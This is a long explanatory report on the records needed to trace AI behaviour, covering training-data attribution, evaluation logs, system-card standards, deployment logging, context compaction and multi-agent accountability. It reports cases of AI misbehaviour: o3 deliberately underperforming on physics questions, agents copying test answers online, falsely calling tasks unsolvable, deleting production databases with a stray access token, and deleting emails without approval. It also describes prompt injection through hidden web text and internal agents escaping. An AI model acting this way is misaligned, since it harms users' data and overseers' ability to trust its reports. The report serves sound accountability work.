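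The Index is also only a rough guide to whether an assessor could explain a model's behaviour. It covers companies' five largest sources of each kind of data, their instructions to data workers and a change log. No indicator deals specifically with graders, training environments or known faults, and the nearest one covers the learning objectives of each stage. A company could score well without having the records used to solve the goblin case. The Index measures what companies publish, which may be very different from what they keep. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36, yet both have since searched large stores of training transcripts.

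### Can anyone trace a behaviour to its data?

Even complete training records may not explain a behaviour, as Anthropic found when it looked for the cause of Mythos 5's conduct. The science linking training data to behaviour is immature.

The obvious test is to remove some examples, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. Nobody can afford to do this for every example, so researchers estimate the result. A common method is the influence function:

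*influence of an example = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ*

Here φ is a measure of the behaviour, such as how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, and ℓ is the model's error on the training example. The gradients, ∇φ and ∇ℓ, describe how each would change if the weights moved slightly. H describes how the total error curves around the final weights, and researchers use its inverse to estimate how the weights would move if the example counted slightly more in training. A positive result means that counting the example more would strengthen the behaviour. Calculating H exactly for a large model is impractical, so researchers approximate it.

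In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to test estimates of how much each training example influences behaviour. They fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a range of other questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the most estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least raised it to almost 55%.

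The estimates were informative, but the model remained badly misaligned without the examples estimated to be worst, and as little as 5% of the data produced roughly the full effect. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, so an assessor who cannot access the original model should be wary of results from a substitute.

Results for broader habits are weaker. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried many standard methods of flagging training examples and found that removing the flagged examples often had very little effect. Models still used bold type, presented both sides of an issue and told users that their feelings were valid. Perhaps so many examples teach these habits that plenty remain after filtering. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly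 to what happened when researchers changed the data.

Tracing worked better for a specific fault in the open model OLMo 2. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports that, after fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It complied with them after the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Because they had a checkpoint from each stage, the researchers knew which stage to examine. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ranked the preference data by its estimated contribution to this fault. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%.

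Pretraining data is much harder to search because there is so much of it. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the examples influence functions flagged were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question. The methods can also select examples based on the wrong feature. *Concept Influence* reports that they sometimes highlighted general text about tax or law just because such terms appeared in the prompt. Retraining is the best check, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

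For now, training data attribution methods are better at suggesting where to look than at proving a cause, which is a particular problem in court. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An assessor should ask for the method to be named before anyone runs it, compare the result with that of at least one other method, and have the model retrained without the suspected examples where that is affordable. Developers should keep the data even if current methods find nothing in it, because better methods may appear while a case is still open.

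## Which records of an evaluation let outsiders check its result?

Developers usually defend the release of a model with its results on evaluations, which are tests of what it can do and how it behaves. Outsiders can check very little from a score alone. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. This suggested that o3 was no better at virology, but OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

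*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have been unable to measure further improvement. The questions had also changed slightly, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Reed and colleagues could still offer an explanation for the difference because OpenAI had stated the format.

Most published results come with less information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results and checked them for the settings needed to repeat each test. For ordinary tests, it looked only for the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks text. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one required setting. For agents, it also looked for the plan and limits of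 the test, and no result included either.

Developers documented their results worse than outsiders did. On 180 combinations of model and test that both had reported, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' gave 16.6% of them on average. A blank entry means only that the information is missing from the public sources Reuel and colleagues used, and the developer may still have it. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Without the settings, readers cannot tell whether someone made a mistake or ran a different test.

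### What gives a score its meaning

A model's name does not identify the version tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that its scores for older models come from those models' latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Evaluators also test unfinished models. In one outside evaluation, SecureBio reported using the newer of two pre-release checkpoints and specified the reasoning setting. An assessor would still need to know whether the developer released that checkpoint or trained it further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

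Developers also change their tests. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the company has merged its "harassment" and "hate" tests and renamed "violence" to "gore". Anyone who compared the new "hate" score with one from an older card would be using results from two different tests.

The record should also state which safeguards the evaluator switched off and how it counted refusals. In SecureBio's evaluation, two of the comparison models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions in some test sets, and SecureBio corrected their scores for this. A low score may mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it refused to answer. Refusals are much less reassuring, because someone may find a way around them.

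Excluding results can change a score just as much. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and 20 of its failures happened because the test computer crashed. Its score is 50% if the evaluator counts those 20 tasks and 62.5% if not. Either choice may be reasonable, but a reader has to know which one the evaluator made.

Kirgis and colleagues collected cases that show the effect of other settings.

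| What to record | A case where it affected the result |
|---|---|
| All instructions, including the system prompt | A test told the agent to abstain, while the scaffold encouraged it to return as much as possible. The conflict lowered its accuracy. |
| Scaffold | Better scaffolds raised results on SWE-bench, a programming test, by as much as 20%. |
| Tools | Installing missing software packages raised results on a hacking test by 10%. |
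| Token and time budget | On hacking tests, results kept rising as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million. |
| Grader and its known errors | A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one test by 16%. An overly strict grader lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result on another by 17%. |

The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a task 80% of the time, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, but all five times only 33% of the time. Evaluators call the first measure pass@5 and the second pass^5. Pass@5 is better for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous at all, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reports it for some weapons-related tests. Pass^5 is more useful to a company that wants a reliable agent.

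### Why Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read the logs

A score can support the wrong conclusion even when every setting has been recorded. Kirgis and colleagues argue that people who evaluate agents need to analyse the logs, and they group the threats to a result's validity by what a reader wants to infer from it.

A score will overstate an agent's ability if the agent cheated. Some web-browsing agents, for example, found the test's dataset on Hugging Face and copied the answers. The score will understate the agent's ability if tools were broken, the grader was wrong or the model held back. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalised for doing too well. Kirgis and colleagues call these problems threats to internal validity.

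An evaluation result has external validity if the ability it measures carries over to real work. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, often because of poor code quality. A pass-or-fail score also gives readers little basis for inferring that a capable agent is safe to use, because an agent that fails through a minor syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project.

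Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not remove the need to read logs, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The events of July 2026 seem to support them. A harder problem is that there are so many logs that evaluators must use AI models to read them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task. That is plausible, but METR's analysis agents missed some data and invented other data, so people still have to check a sample of the models' work.

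### The flawed tasks in tau-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on tau-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. Another model plays the customer. The agent has to look up and change bookings in a database while following the airline's written policy. The test has 50 tasks, and the usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task k times out of k. For k = 5:

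*pass^5 = the average over all tasks of C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)*

Here n is the number of times the agent attempted a task, c is how many of those attempts succeeded, and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the n attempts. If an agent makes five attempts, the task counts as 1 when all five succeed and 0 otherwise. If it makes ten and nine succeed, the task counts as C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 126/252 = 0.5, so one failure in ten attempts halves the score.

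The team ran 13 models on the tasks and first reviewed those that almost no agent solved, or that more capable agents failed relatively often. They gave two AI models the transcripts, the policy and the expected answers, and asked whether each failure was the agent's fault. They then checked every task by hand. Half of the tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading.

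Removing the 25 flawed tasks from the set of 50 raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure had understated the agents' reliability by 48% in relative terms. The agents reliably solved an average of about 10 tasks in both cases (20.8% of 50 is 10.4, and 40.0% of 25 is 10), so the flawed tasks had lowered the score by doubling the number of tasks in the average while adding almost no successes.

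The corrected figure is probably not exact. The AI reviewers' instructions covered only failed attempts, so they would not have found tasks where the grader accepted a wrong answer. Reviewers also disagreed about which tasks were flawed. A team at Amazon had flagged 24, of which 20 were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. But Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own, so the two teams independently agreed that at least 40% of the test was faulty. Kirgis and colleagues published their verdict on each task, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the result.

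The logs showed a difference between models that pass^5 did not. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

### Seven steps for analysing logs

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, published in February 2026, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues from AISI and several other organisations describe a general procedure for analysing logs. They illustrate it with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks on which their agents had done unexpectedly badly.

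1. **Define the purpose.** The team wanted to know whether it could trust the results. It noted the context, including ten runs of every task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the tools and prompts.
2. **Prepare the logs.** It removed incomplete runs and put 1,247 transcripts in a searchable database.
3. **Explore them.** Reading some low-scoring transcripts, the team saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others.
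4. **Refine the question.** The general question of trust became a narrower one about whether refusals had caused the failures, with a list of signs to look for.
5. **Build a scanner.** A scanner is a program or AI model that searches transcripts for a pattern. This one sorted them into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. At first it sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the team clarified its instructions.
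6. **Validate the scanner.** A researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand, and the scanner agreed with 99% of the labels. The comparison also turned up agents that gave up by claiming a task was unsolvable, which the team added to its definition of indirect refusal.
7. **Use the results.** The team counted refusals for each model. It could also rerun the attempts in which a model had refused.

The 99% figure is probably close to the best a scanner can do, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one person supplied the labels. Judging the tau-Bench tasks was harder, and the human reviewers agreed with GPT-5 on only 23 of the 35 tasks it flagged as flawed. An assessor who relies on someone else's log analysis should therefore ask for the scanner's instructions and the human labels as well as the totals.

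Removing incomplete runs made sense for measuring refusals, but an accident investigator would want to see them, because a run that breaks off early may be the one in which something went wrong. Evaluators should filter a copy of the logs and keep the originals.

### What an Inspect log contains

AISI's researchers used Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation tool, which writes a log file for every test. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes the log's fields, which cover most of what an assessor would need.

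| Part of the log | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Test | Name and version of the task, the dataset, the exact version of the code, and the software packages installed |
| Model and scaffold | The model's name and settings, the steps of the scaffold, and any other models with a role in the test |
| Limits | Maximum messages, tokens, time and cost for each attempt |
| Each attempt | Input, expected answer, full conversation, events, score, errors, start and end times, and any limit that stopped it |
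| Later changes | Settings changed during the run, edited scores and attempts marked invalid, with who made the change and when |

Error messages are worth keeping even when they look trivial. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, included a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed only later that the path was there and could have shown the agents they were being tested.

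UK AISI's *Log Files* explains how to export a log's settings and rerun the test with them. The standard log has some gaps, though. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that fail. It records whether the evaluator's code had unsaved changes, but not what they were. The recorded model name may also be general, such as "openai/gpt-4", which does not identify the weights the provider was using that day.

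Evaluators can also alter a finished log. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists commands for excluding attempts from the results or scoring them as empty. These commands have legitimate uses, such as removing attempts that crashed. When someone edits a score with Inspect's own function, the log keeps the original value, the editor's name and the reason. An assessor should still ask for the file as it was when the test ended.

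Developers now have less reason to delete logs to save space. Log files can run to several gigabytes, but recent versions of Inspect avoid storing repeated messages and compress the rest, which makes typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

### How far do system cards meet the reporting standards?

Outsiders usually see a developer's system card, not its logs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what such a document should contain when it reports tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

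- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the evaluators built and graded the test
- how they got the best performance out of the model, which researchers call elicitation
- the model's results, with the number of runs and the uncertainty
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- how the developer interpreted the results

Under STREAM, a report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting it partly. Several criteria would help an assessor judge what a developer could have foreseen. One covers which score would rule a danger in or out, and whether the developer decided this before the test. For example, a developer might state in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. Others cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.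 STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can still earn full marks.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available but predated STREAM. At least one of the three met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but individual entries did much worse. OpenAI's entry for one test of o3 met 11 of 20, while another met 8 of 22. Google DeepMind's entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro never met more than 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or the results that would have proved their conclusions wrong.

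These omissions can hide important facts. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's elicitation and its publication of system prompts, but finds that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can decide what counts as a worrying score after seeing the result.

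Guidance for testing agents is also still developing. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover agent tests or attempts to break safeguards. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including a draft from the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

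### Do developers have to publish the transcripts?

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Once the answers to a test are online, agents can look them up. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the exact solutions to Cybench tasks in published write-ups. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has launched a testing programme that keeps its questions private for this reason. Transcripts of a weapons test could also teach readers dangerous things.

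A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the transcripts private. This preserves the evidence for a later investigation, but until then everyone else has to take the score on trust.

Access on request lets outsiders check a result much sooner. Kirgis and colleagues want independent evaluators to routinely have controlled access to the logs behind a model's published results. Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its report without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen them. This seems the best arrangement for dangerous material, but how well it works depends on who chooses the independent body and what that body may examine. METR, for example, had to accept OpenAI's limits on scope and publication.

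Published sample questions show outsiders what a test is like. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see how much detail the question demands, and a note gives its difficulty relative to the rest of the test. Developers can publish more when a test has no dangerous content. For example, the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench leaderboards have begun to release logs alongside scores.

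A single example cannot show whether the scoring works, but a small random sample can reveal a widespread fault. Five tasks drawn at random from the 50 in tau-Bench Airline, and published with their transcripts, policy and expected answers, would have had a 97% chance of including at least one flawed task. If only one of the 50 had been flawed, the chance would have been 10%. Small samples are therefore a poor way to find rare behaviour, and an assessor looking for it needs access to the full set. An outsider should draw the sample, because a developer that picks its own examples can leave out unfavourable ones.

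## What should be logged when a system is in use?

Once a system is in use, developers have to decide what to log before they know what will go wrong, because strangers write the prompts, other companies run many of the tools, and weeks may pass before anyone notices a mistake. An evaluator, by contrast, chooses the task, supplies the tools and often knows the right answer. The most detailed proposal for what to log comes from Ezell and colleagues, who started with the possible causes of an incident and worked back to the records needed to test each one.

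### Where a failure can start

One framework for analysing AI agents' failures draws on research on human error, which traces an accident from one person's slip back to the working conditions and management decisions behind it. The framework sorts the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are faults that are present in the agent whatever the task. They can lie in the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt or the scaffold. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its system prompt.

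Contextual factors come from the particular use. The user's request may be vague, or it may conflict with the system prompt. A tool may be unavailable, hide its error messages or give the agent more power than the task needs. Information may be missing, wrong or planted by an attacker. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that looks up each customer's orders and usually gives good advice, but gives generic advice whenever the order system limits how many requests the agent can make.

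Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task, and they can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. A coding assistant that is adding payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job, or misinterpret a subscription as a one-off payment. It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out the error handling. The term covers only flaws that show in what agents write and do, and does not imply that they think like people.

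One incident often involves contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. If hidden text in a web page makes an agent send out private data, the page is a contextual factor, the scaffold's failure to filter out the text is a system factor, and the agent's failure to tell the text from its user's request is a cognitive error. Separating them helps because different organisations may have to fix them.

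### Which records test which cause

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and tool information. An activity log holds the inputs and outputs of every part of the system, including filters and any second model that checks the first, so an assessor can see which part let an error through. System documentation, which includes change logs, code and settings, mainly helps assessors check whether system factors contributed to the error. Tool information mainly helps them check for contextual factors. Records of the model's reasoning and actions, with their times and identifiers, help them check for every kind of cause.

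The framework links user prompts and tool instructions only to contextual factors, which seems too narrow, because nobody can tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading it.

A tool's output can matter just as much, so it should be logged too. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment in which some apparent folders were junctions, or pointers to folders elsewhere. The agent followed them into live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. An assessor would need the folder listing the agent received to tell whether it overlooked or misunderstood junctions that were marked as pointers, or whether the tool misleadingly showed them as ordinary folders.

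### What to report and what to keep

Activity logs can contain private data and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues separately list what an incident report should include and what evidence investigators can request.

| Records | In an incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that reveal nothing sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times, locations, anonymised user and session identifiers, and identifiers for the model or component |
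| System | Links to public documents such as the system card; the exact model and system version; settings such as temperature and random seed | Documents on the system's design, training, components, tests and safeguards; a change log for each version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffold |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version and instructions; what the agent could do and reach with it; what access it required; what it collects about users and how it uses this | Each attempted action and its likely purpose; what the tool returned; the instructions the agent received, and how; how the agent got access; data available for personalisation; the tool's state before, during and after; errors and their causes |

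Reports can link to a tool's public instructions, but they should link to an archived copy from the time of the incident. The "likely purpose" of an action is an interpretation, so developers should store it separately from the record of the action.

Developers may not have everything on the list. For example, screenshots from an agent's browser might not show that the user agreed to share data in an earlier session, and only the user may know which software was installed. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer such details, as many software companies already do.

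### A deleted database, one field at a time

Suppose a hotel-booking company asks an agent to repair its staging site, a private copy of the website used for testing. Minutes later, the production database, which holds customers' real bookings, is gone. In the invented log below, a "volume" is a virtual disk.

| Time | Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Versions | Model build 0611, scaffold 3.8.1, storage tool 2.3 |
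| 14:02:07 | System prompt | Repair faults in the staging site. Ask before deleting anything. |
| 14:02:07 | User's prompt | Staging can't connect to its database. Please fix it. |
| 14:03:40 | Retrieved text | Company guide: If staging won't connect, delete volume 71 and create it again. It holds only test data. |
| 14:04:12 | Reasoning | The guide covers this fault. Volume 71 holds only test data, so I can delete it once someone approves. |
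| 14:04:31 | Human approval | Request shown: Delete volume 71 (test data)? Approved by employee 118. |
| 14:04:33 | Tool call | Delete volume 71 |
| 14:04:34 | Tool response | Volume 71 deleted. Environment: production. |

With the whole log, an assessor can give a fairly full account of the deletion. The guide was wrong, perhaps because someone had started using the volume for something else. The agent relied on the guide without checking and repeated the guide's mistake in its request for approval, so the employee approved a deletion that looked harmless. The tool identified the volume as production only after deleting it.

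The account becomes weaker if any one field is missing.

| Missing field | What an assessor can no longer rule out |
|---|---|
| Times | The employee approved the deletion only after it had happened. |
| Versions | A recent update to the model, scaffold or tool introduced the fault. |
| System prompt | The developer told the agent to trust company guides without checking them. |
| User's prompt | The user told the agent to delete volume 71. |
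| Retrieved text | The agent made up the guide's advice. |
| Reasoning | The agent recognised the volume as production and went ahead anyway. |
| Human approval | The agent never asked, or the employee saw a warning and approved the deletion regardless. |
| Tool call | The agent named a different volume, and the tool deleted the wrong one. |
| Tool response | The agent's call failed, and something else deleted the database. |

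The reasoning field is the least reliable part of the log, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision. Even the full log does not show when volume 71 became the production volume or who should have updated the guide. An assessor would need the storage service's history and the guide's earlier versions to find out.

### Two real deletions

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task on the staging site when a login failed. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume at Railway, which hosted the database, with a single command.

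Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and quotes the same command. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower powers existed, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. A record of the options Crane saw when creating the token would help to settle this disagreement.

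They also differ on the backups. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed them, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported the same. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable on the customer's screen, and Railway later recovered the data. Only Railway could see the true state of its storage, which is a good reason for tool providers to keep records too.

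Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. The model wrote this answer, which Crane calls a confession, after the outcome was known, so its reasoning from just before the command would be better evidence. Crane also describes the quoted rules as "consistent with" Cursor's documented system prompt, which suggests that he did not have the exact text the model received.

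In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the database of a developer's personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) relays the developer's account from Reddit. The agent used a tool called Prisma to run a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database as scratch space, and the agent specified the live database. Prisma empties the shadow database before using it, so the command reset all 22 tables.

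A reader who doesn't know Prisma might think the command harmless, since it only makes a comparison. The log has to identify the tool's version so that an assessor can find the instructions that applied.

### The text the model actually saw

The invented log contains the guide's advice as it stood at 14:03:40. A link would not have been enough, because someone would probably correct the page soon after the accident. An assessor who followed the link would then find sound advice and blame the agent for ignoring it.

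The rest of the text a model receives is just as hard to recreate. The scaffold fills in a template that the developer may have edited since, and adds search results that may have changed. In a long session, the scaffold also has to shorten the history, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this shortening, called compaction, works. When the text nears the limit, often at 90–95% of it, the scaffold has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Some scaffolds also replace the results of older tool calls with a short placeholder.

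A summary can leave out the user's rules. Salle and colleagues studied a test in which agents must rebuild a program under three rules: they may not copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An assessor who read only the user's original message would conclude that the agent had ignored a rule, when the rule may no longer have been in the text the agent was working from.

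Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested how compaction affects an agent's actions. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, when a scripted message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction to wait (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

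When Wang and colleagues restated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. So although a missing rule makes a violation more likely, an assessor who finds that a rule was missing cannot be sure that its absence caused the violation.

The experiment imitates a real incident. Willison quotes Summer Yue, who had told an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for permission. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote. The agent kept clearing the inbox while she messaged it to stop.

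As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect such errors from the summary alone, so the scaffold has to keep both the original text and the summary. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history in a file that the agents themselves could consult. This did not improve results, and one model's score on a research test fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A copy for assessors should not have this effect, because the agent doesn't need access to it.

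The safest approach is to log the complete text of every request to the model. These logs can become very large, because an agent's text grows with each step and the scaffold sends all of it again. If each of 100 steps adds 5,000 tokens, the full requests total about 25 million tokens, while the additions total only 500,000. Developers can store each addition once, as AISI's Inspect now does with repeated messages, provided they also log every cut and summary, which outsiders would need to reconstruct the requests.

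### When several agents act together

Suppose two agents had shared the work on the booking site. The first reads the guide and messages the second to delete volume 71, and the second deletes it. The first agent deleted nothing, and the second agent's transcript shows it following an instruction. An assessor could connect the guide to the deletion only through the message between them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging the whole chain, including each agent's actions, the messages that pass work between agents and the intermediate results. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires this. Each running copy of an agent should also have its own lasting identifier so that an assessor can tell apart two copies of the same model.

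An agent's identifier does not show who was responsible for the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, because there may be no single decisive actor to identify afterwards. In the booking example, neither agent caused the deletion alone.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for a way to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Each agent would carry credentials that cover only specified actions, expire and cannot be transferred to another agent. Model developers would supply verifiable information about the model and give notice of important changes. Agent developers would build the system that issues the credentials. Deployers would decide what each agent may do and renew its credentials when the agent or model changes.

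The token in the PocketOS case had none of these protections. It was long-lived, it gave access to the whole account, and anyone who found it could use it. Railway's system treated the agent's request like one from an ordinary script, so its log probably could not show that an agent had sent it.

Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify and audit agents and how to achieve "non-repudiation", meaning evidence that stops someone from later denying an action. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST hopes to adapt existing login standards so that investigators can trace an action to an agent and then to the person who authorized that agent. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that it was too early to tell whether such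 schemes would work at scale, partly because people may tamper with or bypass them.

### Who holds which part of the evidence

At least four organisations may have held evidence about the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS had the conversation with the agent, its own project rules and the file that contained the token. Cursor supplied the scaffold and was probably best placed to record the exact text sent to the model. Anthropic may have had the model's inputs and outputs, depending on its agreement with Cursor. Railway had the command, the token's permissions and the state of the database. The companies could have combined these records much more easily if each request had carried an ID that all of them logged.

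Someone harmed by an agent may not know which companies to ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) argues for a protocol that would trace an agent to its session and account. The model's developer could then warn the operator, stop the agent and preserve the evidence.

AI agents, like human attackers, are hard to trace, but agents act faster and on many systems at once, and they sometimes cause harm that nobody intended. Tracing will probably work best for finding careless operators, since attackers have a strong reason to avoid it.

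Few developers publish plans for this kind of tracing. Sidhu and colleagues looked for tracing measures in the safety frameworks of 11 companies and found explicit ones only in Microsoft's and NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's measure is a watermark in the content its models generate, which would not help anyone find out what deleted a database.

Deployers can also lack information about systems they use every day. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on the case of a company whose tool for screening job applicants is built on another company's model. The tool's developer may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that the tool complies with the law. Employers who use the tool then struggle to oversee it, and rejected applicants have even less access to the evidence.

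When a customer controls the system in which a model runs, the developer may have no log to consult, and the public depends on whatever the customer discloses. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In that war, US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is not evidence that Claude had a role. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek.

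### Models that only the developer uses

Developers also use models they have not released, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. In their monitoring guidelines, which start at deployment and leave out earlier testing, Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording inputs, outputs, versions and settings, and keeping a dated record of every change to the model, its safeguards and its access to tools. Developers could keep the same records when they use unreleased models internally.

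Rules for internal logs should arguably be stricter, because often nobody else has a copy. When an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer and the tool provider have their own records, but when a developer's agent alters the developer's own code or training data, the developer holds all the evidence. OpenAI could learn from Hugging Face's records only because OpenAI's agents had got out.

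A log of internal use should identify the exact checkpoint and record, at the start of every run, whether the run is a test or real work. California's definition of a critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour, so a developer that labelled runs only afterwards could pass off a real incident as a test.

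## Can an assessor run the old system again?

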